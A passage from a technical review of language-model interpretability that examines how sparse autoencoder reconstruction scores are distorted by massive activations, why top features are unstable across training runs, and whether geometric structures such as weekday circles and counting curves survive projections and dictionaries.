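Leaving out the first token cuts PC1's share from 97% to 3% in Llama-3.1-8B and to 4% in GPT-2, which reconciles the two findings about Llama. In Qwen-2.5-7B, however, the share stays at 99.7%, presumably because massive activations also occur later in the text.

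### Sparsity against error in released dictionaries

Sparse autoencoders trade the number of active features against FVU. Delisle and Tan scored SAEs from Gemma Scope, now mostly of historical interest, and from Gemma Scope 2 on the same Wikipedia text, leaving out special tokens. These are the results for a middle layer of a small model from each family:

| SAE suite and model | Dictionary size | Active features | FVU |
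|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope, Gemma 2 2B | 16,384 | 42 | 0.245 |
| Gemma Scope, Gemma 2 2B | 16,384 | 82 | 0.206 |
| Gemma Scope, Gemma 2 2B | 65,536 | 38 | 0.213 |
| Gemma Scope, Gemma 2 2B | 65,536 | 74 | 0.177 |
| Gemma Scope 2, Gemma 3 1B | 16,384 | 22 | 0.166 |
| Gemma Scope 2, Gemma 3 1B | 16,384 | 61 | 0.124 |
| Gemma Scope 2, Gemma 3 1B | 65,536 | 21 | 0.154 |
| Gemma Scope 2, Gemma 3 1B | 65,536 | 60 | 0.113 |

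Adding active features lowers the reconstruction error more than enlarging the dictionary does. In Gemma 3 1B, tripling the number of active features lowers the error by about a quarter, while quadrupling the dictionary lowers it by less than a tenth. Gemma Scope 2 appears to leave about half as much unexplained as its predecessor, though much of that difference is an artefact.

Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, studied what happens as dictionaries grow, training SAEs with up to 16 million features on GPT-4. The error fell as a power of the dictionary size, but the curve fitted much better once they added a constant that no increase in size removes. Their fit for n features, of which k are active, is

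L(n, k) = exp(−0.50 + 0.26 ln k − 0.017 ln n − 0.042 ln k ln n) + exp(−1.32 − 0.085 ln k)

The second term does not depend on n, so it sets a floor on the predicted error. With 32 active features, the floor is 0.20. The first term is 0.22 for a dictionary of 131,072 features and 0.10 for one of 16.8 million, so making the dictionary 128 times larger lowers the predicted error from 0.42 to 0.30. Most of the remaining error is the floor, and allowing 128 active features instead of 32 lowers it only to 0.18.

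Gao and colleagues did not expect a floor. They tentatively suggest that activations may contain other kinds of structure, or unstructured noise, which is much harder for a dictionary to learn. They extrapolated the floor from the dictionary sizes they trained, and they point out that an infinitely wide dictionary could rebuild every activation perfectly with one active feature, because it would have a direction for each. Such a dictionary would explain nothing, which is a good reason not to treat low error as the goal.

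### What a high score can hide

Delisle and Tan show that massive activations can make FVU look excellent while an SAE misses much of what varies from token to token. Write w₁ for the share of variance along PC1. The leftover splits into a part along PC1 and a part at right angles to it, and by Pythagoras their squared lengths add up. Hence

FVU = w₁ × FVU(PC1) + (1 − w₁) × FVU(rest)

where each FVU on the right compares the error in one part with the variance in the same part. Delisle and Tan call the last one content FVU. In their SAEs the error along PC1 was under 0.3% of the total error, so the first term nearly vanishes and

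FVU(rest) / FVU ≈ 1/(1 − w₁).

In GPT-2, w₁ is about 0.97, and the SAE leaves 14% of the variance outside PC1 unexplained. The overall FVU is then 0.03 × 0.14 = 0.0042, about 33 times smaller than the FVU outside PC1. The SAE therefore explains 99.6% of the total variance, but the PC1 coordinate alone would explain 97%.

Qwen-2.5-7B is the extreme case. Its SAE explains 99.96% of the variance but misses 33% of the variance outside PC1, so the overall score understates that error by a factor of about 890. The PC1 coordinate alone would score 99.89%, so the other features add only 0.07 percentage points to the score.

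The same arithmetic makes FVU misleading for comparisons between layers. Suppose that SAEs at two layers of Pythia-160M both leave 15% of the variance outside PC1 unexplained. In the middle of the network, where w₁ is 0.93, the FVU is 0.07 × 0.15 ≈ 0.01. After the eleventh layer, where w₁ is 0.45, it is 0.55 × 0.15 ≈ 0.08. The second SAE's FVU is about eight times higher, although both SAEs explain the same share of the variance outside PC1.

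PC1 also accounts for most of Gemma Scope 2's apparent advantage. Outside PC1, the Gemma Scope 2 dictionary with 61 active features has an FVU of 0.27, and the Gemma Scope dictionary with 82 active features has an FVU of 0.26. The halving of the overall score is therefore not evidence that the newer SAEs are better, although this comparison can't rule that out because the models and sparsity levels differ.

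SAEs still reconstruct activations far better than PCA. Delisle and Tan compared them at 64 coefficients per token. Fixed PCA used the 64 components after PC1 for every token, while adaptive PCA used each token's 64 largest coefficients outside PC1. The table gives the share of variance outside PC1 that each method leaves unexplained.

| Model | Fixed PCA | Adaptive PCA | SAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 54% | 36% | 14% |
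| Pythia-1.4B | 66% | 53% | 23% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 69% | 59% | 25% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 59% | 47% | 32% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 52% | 43% | 21% |

(The Qwen figure is 32% rather than 33% because this comparison used different text.) Adaptive PCA is the fairer comparison because it can also use different directions for each token. The SAE still has a modest advantage because it has more directions to choose from. In GPT-2, specifying 64 of 3,072 features takes roughly 440 bits, while specifying 64 of 767 components takes about 310. That difference seems too small to explain a drop from 36% to 14%, so the learned directions must be better suited to the data.

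### Unstable features

Massive activations also affect which features look important. Delisle and Tan trained SAEs several times on the same activations, changing only the random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the data. They counted a feature as shared if the other run had a direction whose cosine similarity with it was at least 0.7. They ranked features' importance by how much the model's loss rose when each one was set to zero in the spliced reconstruction.

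In GPT-2, 47 of the 50 most important features had no match in another run, compared with about 27 of 50 features picked at random. In five models with a dominant PC1, between 43.5 and 48 of the top 50 had no match on average. This is surprising, since features that matter a lot to the model ought to be easier to find again.

The cause is that an SAE can rebuild one direction in many ways. Let PC1 be (1, 0, 0), and suppose that one run learns the directions (0.6, 0.8, 0) and (0.6, −0.8, 0). With a weight of 5 on each, they rebuild a massive activation exactly:

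(3, 4, 0) + (3, −4, 0) = (6, 0, 0)

Another run can also reconstruct the activations perfectly, using the directions (0.6, 0, 0.8) and (0.6, 0, −0.8). No direction from one run has a cosine above 0.36 with a direction from the other, so the two runs share none of these features.

The example also shows why such features seem so important. Removing the first one takes away (3, 4, 0), which leaves an error of 3 along PC1 and an error of 4 outside it, where there was nothing to rebuild. Delisle and Tan checked this in four models by removing only the part of each feature outside PC1, which reproduced 88–100% of the damage. The features' importance scores therefore mostly reflect a broken cancellation inside the SAE, not a concept the model needs.

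They call these features tiles. Each model has 38 to 106 tiles, about 1% of the features in use. At most 2.6% of the tiles recur in another run.

Limiting only the number of active features in an SAE does not favor one set of tiles over another. Penalizing the total size of the weights does, because the two tiles above need a total weight of 10, while a single feature along PC1 would need 6. Adding this penalty in GPT-2 raised sharing among the top 50 from 6% to 95%, with less than a 1% change in sparsity or reconstruction error. But the number of features partly aligned with PC1 also rose, from 65 to about 1,300, so the runs converged on a solution that still spread PC1 across many features instead of gathering it into one.

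The ranking's apparent instability also depends on how importance is measured. When Delisle and Tan replaced a feature's positive values with other positive values it commonly takes, instead of zero, sharing in GPT-2 was 83%. Ranking features by their effect on tokens after the first gave 70%. Most of the instability in GPT-2 therefore comes from zeroing features at the first token. Zeroing alone does not explain the instability in Pythia-1.4B, where sharing was only 28% even with common positive values as replacements.

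### Handling the first component separately

Delisle and Tan propose a correction called bypass. They subtract the PC1 part from each activation, train the SAE on what remains, and add the PC1 part back before splicing. In the models with the problem, sharing among the top 50 features rose from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%.

Reconstruction improved in every model, but usually only slightly. Outside PC1, the unexplained share fell from 33% to 22% in Qwen-2.5-7B, and by less than 5% of its original value in the other models. Splicing the new reconstruction into Qwen raised the model's loss 44% less than splicing in the old one. Qwen probably gains so much because its standard SAE uses about 27 of its 64 active features on PC1 even for ordinary tokens, compared with about 3 in GPT-2. Reducing the SAE to 63 active features to offset the extra PC1 coefficient preserved 99% of the gain, so the extra coefficient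 does not explain it.

For an existing SAE, one can instead exclude from the importance ranking any feature whose squared cosine with PC1 is at least 0.01. This removes 1–4% of the features and makes the rest of the ranking about as stable as retraining does, but does not change the reconstruction.

Neither method makes SAE features reproducible in general, since only 44–68% of the whole dictionary recurs in another run even with bypass. In GPT-2, Qwen and the Pythia models, the new top features are easier for another language model to describe, but in Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma 2 2B they are harder. Classifiers built on 20 features changed by at most one percentage point on average. Delisle and Tan also tried to flip a model's choice between "is" and "are" by editing five of the top features. The success rate went from zero to 7% in GPT-2, 38% in Pythia-1.4B and 2% in Qwen, and stayed at zero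 in Pythia-160M.

PC1 also matters to the models' predictions. Replacing its coefficient with the overall average raised the loss of Llama-3.1-8B from 2.60 to 4.61. Using the average for each token position instead brought the loss back to 2.60, so in Llama the coefficient seems to carry little information beyond position. In Qwen, using the per-position average left the loss at 4.44, compared with 2.58 originally. Qwen's PC1 coefficient must therefore carry some information that varies with the text, so "content" is a slightly misleading name for everything outside PC1.

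### The share that anyone has interpreted

Even a good score outside PC1 covers every feature in the dictionary, but an explanation normally mentions only a few. *From Correlation to Cause* (Munigety, 2026) measured the difference in GPT-2 small, using sentences such as "When Mary and Tom went to the park, Tom gave a book to", where the correct completion is the name that appears only once. Munigety trained an SAE with 1,024 features on the activation at the last token, then looked for features that fire when a particular name is the answer.

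The full SAE explained 99.7% of the variance on 500 new prompts. The fifteen features that Munigety interpreted as representing names explained 30.7%. The other features may encode the place, the object, the sentence structure or something else, and the 99.7% score is not evidence for any claim about them.

The prompts all follow one template with 16 names, 7 places and 7 objects, which allows only 23,520 different sentences, and the SAE saw 2,000 of them in training. The 99.7% score is therefore weak evidence of how the SAE would do on ordinary text. The 30.7% may also be less poor than it sounds, because each of the fifteen features responds strongly to one name, so probably only one or two of them contribute much on any given prompt. Keeping only the most active feature on each prompt, whatever it represents, explained 25%.

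### What a score should report

A reconstruction score is hard to interpret without knowing what the analyst subtracted and rescaled first. Before scoring, Gao and colleagues subtract the average of each activation's coordinates from that activation and scale the result to length one, so that a massive activation counts no more than any other. Delisle and Tan found that, for one of their GPT-2 dictionaries, the FVU outside PC1 was 1.03 times the overall FVU after this scaling and 10.9 times in the original units.

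The treatment of the first token and the length of the texts matter just as much. Delisle and Tan scored one released SAE for Pythia-160M on texts of different lengths. Its FVU was 0.02 with 128-token texts and 0.12 with 2,049-token texts, because first tokens make up a larger proportion of shorter texts. The FVU outside PC1 was nearly the same at both lengths, 0.19 and 0.18.

Leaving out unusual tokens, as Lieberum and colleagues did with special tokens in Gemma Scope, is reasonable if the score is reported with that restriction. The SAE may fail badly on tokens excluded from its training. Qwen Scope, a 2026 collection of SAEs for Qwen models, excluded extremely long activations from training. At layer 18 of Qwen3-8B, one of its SAEs has an FVU of 0.23 on all tokens and 0.33 without the 0.8% of tokens with the longest activations, so including them appears to help. Outside PC1, however,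 the FVU is 0.34 without those tokens and 20.8 with them, which is about twenty times the squared error of predicting the mean.

Reporting w₁ and the FVU outside PC1 exposes such cases. The middle layers of Pythia-160M have no second dominant direction, since the second component holds less than 1% of the variance. Removing up to 50 components there made the top features little more stable than removing one did.

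A gain from treating one direction separately should also be compared with the gain from treating a random direction the same way, since any separate coefficient gives the method a little extra information. Delisle and Tan ran this control on crosscoders, SAEs that reconstruct two activations of the same token together. Bypassing PC1 raised the sharing of top features from 3–4% to 83–93%, while bypassing a random direction resulted in 1–3%.

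If a conclusion rests on a handful of named features, the relevant score is the one for those features alone. Measuring it takes little compute, since it only requires setting all other weights to zero and measuring FVU again. A random set of features that fire about as often would provide a baseline. Without one, it is hard to say whether 30.7% is a lot for fifteen features.

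## Whether distances, angles and curved shapes survive

A reconstruction score measures the error on each activation separately, so it can look good even when a projection flattens a circle of activations. Detecting the flattening requires comparing activations with each other.

### Four measures on one example

Suppose a model stores the seven days of the week as evenly spaced points on a circle of radius 1, and a projection keeps only the horizontal axis. The projection loses half the variance and places the days on a line, where three pairs coincide.

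Distance correlation compares the distances between all pairs of points before and after projection. On the circle, the 21 pairs of days are 0.87, 1.56 or 1.95 apart, depending on how many days separate them. On the line, the distance also depends on where the pair is on the circle, and the correlation with the original distances is only 0.49.

Nearest-neighbour overlap is the average share of each point's k nearest points that are still among its k nearest after projection. With k = 2, each day's nearest points should be the day before and the day after. The overlap is 57%, counting ties as half, compared with 33% expected for neighbours chosen at random.

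Linear centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares dot products instead of distances. It subtracts the mean from each set of points, computes the dot products between all pairs within each set, and takes the cosine similarity between the two tables of dot products. Procrustes alignment shifts, rotates, reflects and rescales one set of points to bring it as close as possible to the other. The error is the squared distance that remains.

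| Measure | Score for the flattened circle | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Distance correlation | 0.49 | collapse of a few close pairs |
| Neighbour overlap, k = 2 | 57% | actual distances, and everything beyond the nearest k |
| Linear CKA | 0.71 | directions with little variance |
| Procrustes error | 0.50 | directions with little variance |

All four ignore shifts, rotations and changes of overall scale. For a PCA projection, the Procrustes error is simply the share of variance left out, so it adds nothing to FVU. CKA also follows from the variances λᵢ. If PCA keeps k components,

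CKA = √( (λ₁² + … + λ_k²) / (λ₁² + … + λ_d²) ).

Because of the squares, CKA stays close to 1 when a projection keeps a dominant component and drops the others. If the first component holds 97% of the variance and a hundred others share the rest equally, keeping only the first gives a CKA above 0.9999.

*Binary Sparse Codes* (2026) notes that similarity preservation has no single canonical definition, and separates tests of local neighbourhoods from tests that correlate whole distance matrices. Both kinds of test can miss the merging of distinct points. In the earlier example with points at (±10, ±0.5), keeping only the first coordinate merges the four points into two, yet the distance correlation is still above 0.999 and every point keeps its nearest neighbour, now at distance zero. Detecting this requires checking the shortest distances separately.

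### Rogue dimensions

Many comparisons of activations use cosine similarity, the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths. A dot product is a sum over coordinates, so each coordinate's contribution can be calculated. *All Bark and No Bite* (Timkey and van Schijndel, 2021) measured these contributions in four models with 768 dimensions each, using 500,000 random pairs of tokens from Wikipedia. In the last layer of GPT-2, the average cosine was 0.89, and three coordinates contributed 97% of it. In two layers of XLNet, a single coordinate contributed more than 99% of the average. Timkey and van Schijndel call these coordinates rogue dimensions.

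A coordinate with a large but constant value would raise all the cosines but carry little information about which tokens are similar. Rogue dimensions distort cosines more because they also vary a lot. When Timkey and van Schijndel removed three coordinates from GPT-2's last layer, the new cosines explained only 23% of the variance in the old ones. In XLNet's last layer, the new cosines explained 3% after one coordinate was removed.

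They also set each coordinate to zero and used KL divergence to measure how much the model's predictions changed. In the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, the coordinates that dominated cosine similarity had almost no effect on the predictions, though the mismatch was milder in BERT. A projection that kept only these dominant coordinates could therefore preserve cosine similarity quite well while destroying the model's predictions.

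Rogue dimensions respond strongly to full stops and to the first token of a text, so they probably overlap with the massive activations described in the previous section. Standardisation, subtracting the mean and dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation, was the remedy that worked best. Cosines then agreed better with human judgements of word similarity in almost every layer. Late layers, which had seemed to lose word meanings, did about as well as middle ones.

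Standardisation amounts to choosing a different inner product, and it works because the rogue directions line up with individual coordinates. Rotating the stream first would spread each rogue direction over many coordinates, and dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation would then help much less.

Newer models differ widely. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) reports values of around 8,000 in Qwen2.5-1.5B, but a maximum of only 30–40 in Llama-3-8B. (The Llama figure is hard to square with that model's massive activations unless the measurements left out the first token.)

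Outlier coordinates can be useful to the model. *Not a nuisance but a useful heuristic* (2025) examined last-layer coordinates that, unlike massive activations, take extreme values on most inputs. It found them in many modern models and traced them to a heuristic of always predicting frequent words. Deleting such coordinates before measuring similarity therefore removes something the model uses, though it may still be sensible.

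The problem also affects comparisons between models. *Shared Emotion Geometry Across Small Language Models* (2026) computed a table of cosine-based distances between emotions for each of twelve models, then correlated the tables. The table for the base version of Gemma 3 1B had correlations of only 0.17–0.25 with the other eleven, including 0.19 with that of its own instruction-tuned version. The paper attributes this to measurement noise, because the cosines in that model are too uniform to carry much signal. This seems right, since a model that represented emotions unusually should still resemble its own instruction-tuned version. Repeating the comparison on standardised activations would test this explanation.

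Cosine similarity is safer to use with sentence-embedding models. *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings* (2026) points out that their fine-tuning makes cosine similarity reflect similarity in meaning. Ordinary language-model training does not do this for the residual stream.

### Days of the week on a circle

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, searched GPT-2 and Mistral 7B for features that need more than one dimension, such as the circle of weekdays. They call a two-dimensional feature reducible if some rotation splits it into two quantities that are independent, as latitude and longitude might be, or that are never active together. A circle is irreducible because knowing a point's horizontal position narrows its vertical position to two values.

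Engels and colleagues grouped SAE directions by cosine similarity, rebuilt activations from one group at a time, and ran PCA on the result. They found circles for the days of the week, the months and the years of the twentieth century in GPT-2, and for days and months in Mistral 7B.

A linear projection can recover such a circle exactly, but only if it keeps the two dimensions the circle lies in. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, gave Llama-3.1-8B sentences of the form "It was {time} on {day}", with 22 times and seven days. The first principal component encoded the time, and the circle of days lay in the second and third. Keeping only the top two components would therefore flatten the circle onto a line.

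SAEs spread the circle over many features. Two directions span its plane, but rebuilding most points would require both to be active, which the sparsity penalty discourages. Engels and colleagues argue that an SAE will instead learn many directions around the circle. With only the nearest of twelve evenly spaced directions active, the average squared error is still small, about 2% of the squared radius.

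Engels and colleagues also found that Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B use these circles to answer questions about adding days or months. Their interventions support treating the circle as a unit of the computation. The weekday circle in Mistral 7B also seems to represent time continuously, with early times shifting a day's activation towards the previous day and late times towards the next.

Gupta and colleagues dispute the continuity. In Llama-3.1-8B, 99.8% of the variation between times of day lay outside the weekday plane. Within the plane, times of day shifted the activations by at most 6.3°, while neighbouring days were 44–60° apart. Phrases such as "very rainy" caused shifts similar in size to those from times of day.

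They then used prompts such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around" and moved the activation at the weekday token along the circle, which hardly changed the predicted hour. Moving it the same distance along the part of the early–late difference that lies off the circle changed the prediction by one to two hours.

Steering around the circle at layer 2 also had a step-like effect on the output, with predictions changing little near each day and quickly in between. Sensitivity to small changes had seven minima, one at each day, which extended inwards and outwards like spokes. When Gupta and colleagues collected nearly 50,000 excerpts of web text ending in a weekday, the activations clustered around the seven spokes, with few in between.

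Excluding all weekday-related tokens from the output shrank the steps but did not eliminate them, so the output vocabulary's separate tokens for the days may explain only part of the effect. Steering at layer 28, close to the output, gave a smoother response.

*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* also found smooth changes in token probabilities when steering Llama-3.1-8B between neighbouring days at layer 19. This is weak evidence of continuity. If the difference between the scores for "Wednesday" and "Thursday" changes steadily along the path, the probabilities follow a smooth curve whether or not the midpoint means anything. The circle seems to describe the arrangement of the seven days accurately, but the arcs between them come mostly from the curve researchers drew through the points.

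### Character counts on a curve

Counting is a better example of a curve with meaningful points along its whole length. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, determines when to break a line in fixed-width text. The model receives tokens rather than letters, so it has to add up their lengths to compute how full the line is.

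Gurnee and colleagues found that the model represents the character count on a curve within a low-dimensional space. Families of sparse features divide the curve into stretches, with each feature active over a limited range of counts. The researchers compare these features to place cells, which fire in an animal's brain when it is in a particular location.

The curvature helps a network that reads the count using dot products. Along a straight line, a dot product can only rise, fall or stay constant, so it can't be higher at a count of 40 than at both 10 and 70. On a circular arc, the dot product with a point's own direction is largest at that point. A one-dimensional projection might keep the counts in order, but a later layer could no longer pick out a middle value with a single dot product.

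The model then compares the count with the line width. Attention heads "twist" the curve to estimate the distance to the end of the line. The model arranges this estimate and others at right angles, so a flat boundary can separate cases that need a line break from those that do not. Gurnee and colleagues tested this account by intervening on the model. They also found character sequences that hijack the counting mechanism, and they compare these sequences to visual illusions.

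In a follow-up on open models, T-Tech's *chasing the counting manifold in open llms* also found SAE features with hill-shaped responses to position. Automatically generated descriptions of these features often missed their role in counting, understandably, since the places where a feature fires (for example, 35 to 45 characters into a line) have little in common across texts except their position.

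### Beliefs in a triangle

In a small artificial setting, theory can predict the correct shape in advance. Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, trained one-layer transformers with a 64-dimensional residual stream on sequences from a hidden Markov model with three hidden states, which emits one of three tokens at each step. α controls how strongly each state favours its own token, and x is the probability of moving to each of the other two states.

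The best predictor tracks the probability of each of the three hidden states. These probabilities make up its belief, and they add up to one, so every possible belief is a point in a triangle. With α = 0.6 and x = 0.15, the belief starts at (0.33, 0.33, 0.33). Seeing token 0 moves it to (0.60, 0.20, 0.20), and seeing token 1 next moves it to (0.32, 0.51, 0.17). The beliefs after all possible sequences form a fractal.

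PCA plots of the final activations closely resemble this pattern. The table gives the share of variance that the leading components explain.

| x | α | One component | Two | Three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 0.2 | 96% | 98% | 99% |
| 0.15 | 0.6 | 49% | 77% | 98% |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 46% | 71% | 89% |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 65% | 86% | 97% |

A triangle is two-dimensional, but two components leave up to 29% of the variance unexplained. The source treats its three states alike, so one would expect the triangle to occupy two components that explain similar amounts of variance. In the second row, the components explain 49%, 27% and 21%, which suggests that the triangle lies mainly in the second and third. If so, the single component that explains 96% in the first row may contain little of the belief geometry.

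The strongest evidence that the shape matters comes from the attention weights. Attention can add a separate correction for each earlier token, but it cannot carry out the exact update, which depends on the tokens in between. In theory, each correction is multiplied by 1 − 3x for every step back, or 0.55 when x = 0.15. For the sequence above, the separate corrections add up to (0.35, 0.53, 0.13), close to the exact belief. The trained attention weights followed this pattern of decay, and the MLP then warped the result towards the exact shape.

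When x is above one third, the factor is negative and the corrections alternate in sign. Attention weights cannot be negative, so one head cannot produce this pattern. With x = 0.5, models with one head had an incomplete version of the triangle and made worse predictions, and adding a second head fixed both. This links the geometry to performance, but Piotrowski and colleagues did not move activations within the triangle to see whether predictions changed to match, nor did they train SAEs on these models.

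### What an SAE does to a known shape

*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* reports the closest test of SAEs on known shapes. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues placed 48 shapes, including circles, spheres, helices and Möbius strips, in a 128-dimensional space and built artificial activations by adding a few of them together. They then trained SAEs with 512 directions.

An SAE captures a shape compactly if a small fixed group of features can rebuild every point on it. For a circle, the group only needs to span the circle's plane. The SAEs did this best with about four active features per activation. With fewer, they split shapes across unrelated groups of features, and with more, they used many redundant features for the same shape.

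SAEs trained on layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B did not capture known shapes compactly. Bhalla and colleagues tested five SAE designs, with 64 to 256 active features, and kept only SAEs that explained over 85% of the variance. For each shape, they added features one at a time, choosing whichever explained the most remaining variance. The explained variance kept rising well after there were more features than the shape had dimensions. For calendar years, most of the SAEs had some features that fired on years with a particular last digit and others that fired on years in a particular decade.

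Whether an SAE preserves the original geometry depends on which of its outputs is compared. Suppose the activations for the seven days of the week lie on a circle, and an SAE with one feature for each day reconstructs them perfectly. The reconstructions form the same circle, but only the decoder's directions hold that arrangement. In the list of feature activities, each day has a single nonzero entry in a different place, so if the entries are equal, Monday is exactly as far from Tuesday as from Thursday.

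This fits what Bhalla and colleagues found for the shapes representing days and colours. For each shape, they took the three most relevant features and compared the raw feature activities, the partial reconstructions, and the original activations projected onto the span of the features' directions. The projection recovered the continuous shape best. They also found that features for the same shape often have dissimilar directions, so grouping features by cosine similarity, as Engels and colleagues did, can miss them. Grouping them by how often they fire together worked better.

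Good reconstruction limits the error in distances. By the triangle inequality, the distance between two reconstructions differs from the original distance by at most the combined length of the two leftovers. In units of a typical activation's distance from the mean, two random activations are about 1.41 apart and leftovers at an FVU of 0.1 are about 0.32 long, so the error is at most about 0.63, or 45% of the original distance. The error will be much smaller for most pairs, because leftovers rarely point in the directions that maximize it. But two activations less than 0.63 apart could have the same reconstruction.

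There seem to be few direct measurements of how well SAEs preserve pairwise distances in language models. The evidence on curved shapes comes from plots and from the variance that groups of features explain, neither of which gives the error for individual pairs. One could measure distance preservation with little compute by calculating distance correlation and neighbour overlap for both the feature activities and the reconstructions, after removing any dominant component, and reporting close pairs separately.

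### Local coordinates

A curved shape looks almost flat close up, so another option is to use a separate flat subspace for each region. Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, did this with a mixture of factor analyzers (MFA). Each region k has a centre μ_k and a small set of directions W_k, and the model describes an activation in that region as

x = μ_k + W_k z + noise.

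An MFA describes an activation by the region it probably belongs to and its coordinates z within that region. Shafran and colleagues used ten directions per region and trained on 100 million activations. Like an SAE, an MFA can use different directions for different tokens, but it groups each region's directions into one coordinate system.

They compared the mean squared reconstruction error with that of public SAEs and of K-means, which replaces each activation with the nearest of a fixed set of centres.

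| Model and layer | SAE | MFA, 1,000 regions | MFA, 8,000 | MFA, 32,000 | K-means, 32,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 6 | 0.592 | 1.098 | 0.896 | 0.800 | 1.104 |
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 18 | 4.595 | 5.430 | 4.678 | 4.477 | 5.966 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, layer 8 | 0.023 | 0.005 | 0.004 | 0.004 | 0.005 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, layer 22 | 0.038 | 0.064 | 0.051 | 0.045 | 0.066 |

In Shafran and colleagues' table, the largest MFA has slightly lower error than the SAE at Gemma's layer 18, and every MFA has lower error than the SAE at Llama's layer 8, although they write that SAEs have lower error in all settings. The Llama result looks suspicious, because even K-means has much lower error than the SAE. Massive activations could explain it. If the first token's activation is nearly constant, K-means can place a centre right on it, while even a small percentage error by the SAE on that token would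 dominate its average.

An MFA with 32,000 regions has 352,000 centres and directions in total, compared with about 65,000 directions in the Gemma SAE. But each activation mostly needs only a choice of region and ten coordinates, and the MFA does well for such a short description.

The local coordinates sometimes carry information that the region alone does not. In a test of isolating the part of an activation that determines Gemma's answer to a multiple-choice question, the MFA scored 80%. Using only the centres lowered this to 39%, and a single set of directions with no division into regions scored 35%. For an entity's continent, country or language, the centres alone did about as well as the full MFA.

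An MFA cannot preserve all local geometry, because it drops any variation outside a region's ten directions. Each region has its own axes, so coordinates from different regions are not directly comparable. To find the distance between two points in different regions, one has to rebuild both activations and measure the distance between them. Activations unlike those in the training text may fall outside every region, and the nearest region then describes them poorly.

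### Curves that PCA creates

PCA plots can contain curves that do not correspond to anything meaningful. Suppose a hundred points lie in a row and each feature responds only within a short stretch, like the SAE features that divide up a character count. Points far apart share no features, so those 50 places apart look no closer than those 90 places apart. The first principal component is close to half a cosine wave along the row, and the second is close to a full wave. Because cos 2θ = 2cos²θ − 1, plotting one against the other gives a parabola, often called a horseshoe. Position along the row is the only real variable, and the second axis does not add another.

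A random walk that takes independent steps in a space with very many dimensions has the same problem. For a long walk, the kth principal component is again close to a cosine wave, with k half-waves from start to finish, and it accounts for a share of 6/(π²k²) of the variance. The first three components account for about 61%, 15% and 7%. The plot shows a smooth, low-dimensional curve even though the steps are independent.

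This matters for paths through the layers of a transformer, because each layer adds an update to the stream. Fernando and Guitchounts found that activations in Llama 3.1 8B follow curved paths in the plane of the first two components. A thousand texts gave similar paths, so the updates must have something in common across texts. But adding up the same series of updates for every text would produce similar curves even if the updates were unrelated to one another, so the bend itself needs no special explanation.

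Fernando and Guitchounts plotted each coordinate of the residual stream against its rate of change across layers. They counted about 10.7 rotations on average, compared with roughly zero when they shuffled the layers. On such a plot, a point moves right when the rate is positive and left when it is negative, so almost any fluctuating sequence will tend to circle in the same direction. Shuffling the layers after computing the rates would destroy this tendency whether or not the rotations were meaningful, so it could not rule out an artefact. A better control would keep the length of each layer's update, randomise its direction, and then repeat the whole analysis.

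The evidence for the weekday circle is stronger. Seven points can appear around a circle in 360 different orders, ignoring rotations and reflections, so the calendar order has a 1 in 360 chance of arising at random. A horseshoe could also put the days in order, but it would leave a wide gap between the two ends of the week. Gupta and colleagues measured gaps of 44–60° between neighbouring days, all close to the 51° of an evenly spaced circle.

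Seven weekday averages span at most six dimensions, so two components would explain about a third of their variance even if the days were unrelated and equally far apart. Gupta and colleagues chose the weekday plane using a third of their web excerpts and analysed the rest, which guards against picking a plane that suits only one sample. Holding out data would not expose a horseshoe or a random-walk curve, since both would reappear in new data from the same process.

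An intervention can test whether the model uses a shape if it changes little else. Fernando and Guitchounts moved activations to chosen points in their two-component plane and found that those moved in the middle layers tended to return towards the usual path. However, they replaced the whole activation with a point in the plane, which also removed everything outside the plane. Later updates are also larger, so they could outweigh an early displacement even if the model has no mechanism for correcting it. Isolating the effect of the shape would require changing only the two coordinates in the plane and comparing the result with that of an equally long move in another direction, as Gupta and colleagues did for the time of day.

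## What the leftover contains

An SAE leaves something out of almost every activation, and the remedy depends on what is missing. If the leftover consists of features the SAE has not learned, a larger dictionary should capture them. If it consists of structure present on most tokens, a sparse dictionary may never represent it efficiently. Some of the leftover may also come from errors on features the SAE has learned, and some may be noise that no later layer uses.

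### Predicting the leftover from the activation

In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), Engels, Smith and Tegmark tested how well a linear function of the activation predicts the leftover. They used public SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, fitted each regression on 150,000 activations and scored it on another 97,000. They skipped the first 200 tokens of each text, which excluded the massive activations at the first token.

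Write e for the leftover. One regression predicts its squared length, and the other predicts the vector itself:

|e|² ≈ a·x + c

e ≈ Bx + b

The regression explained 70–95% of the variance in the squared length in most of the network, but much less in the first few and last few layers. The activation's length, the number of active features and the model's loss on the token were all much worse predictors. The token's identity was also a much worse predictor, except in the first few layers.

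Missing features would let a linear regression on the activation predict the squared length of the leftover. Suppose features are at right angles and each is either absent or present at a fixed strength. If the SAE has missed two features, which contribute (3, 0) and (0, 4), the leftover is (3, 0), (0, 4) or (3, 4) when at least one is present. Its dot product with a = (3, 4) is then 9, 16 or 25, which is exactly its squared length. The learned features are at right angles to a, so the whole activation has the same dot product with a. But the high R² is only suggestive, because the regression would also work if the SAE made larger mistakes on some kinds of text, such as code.

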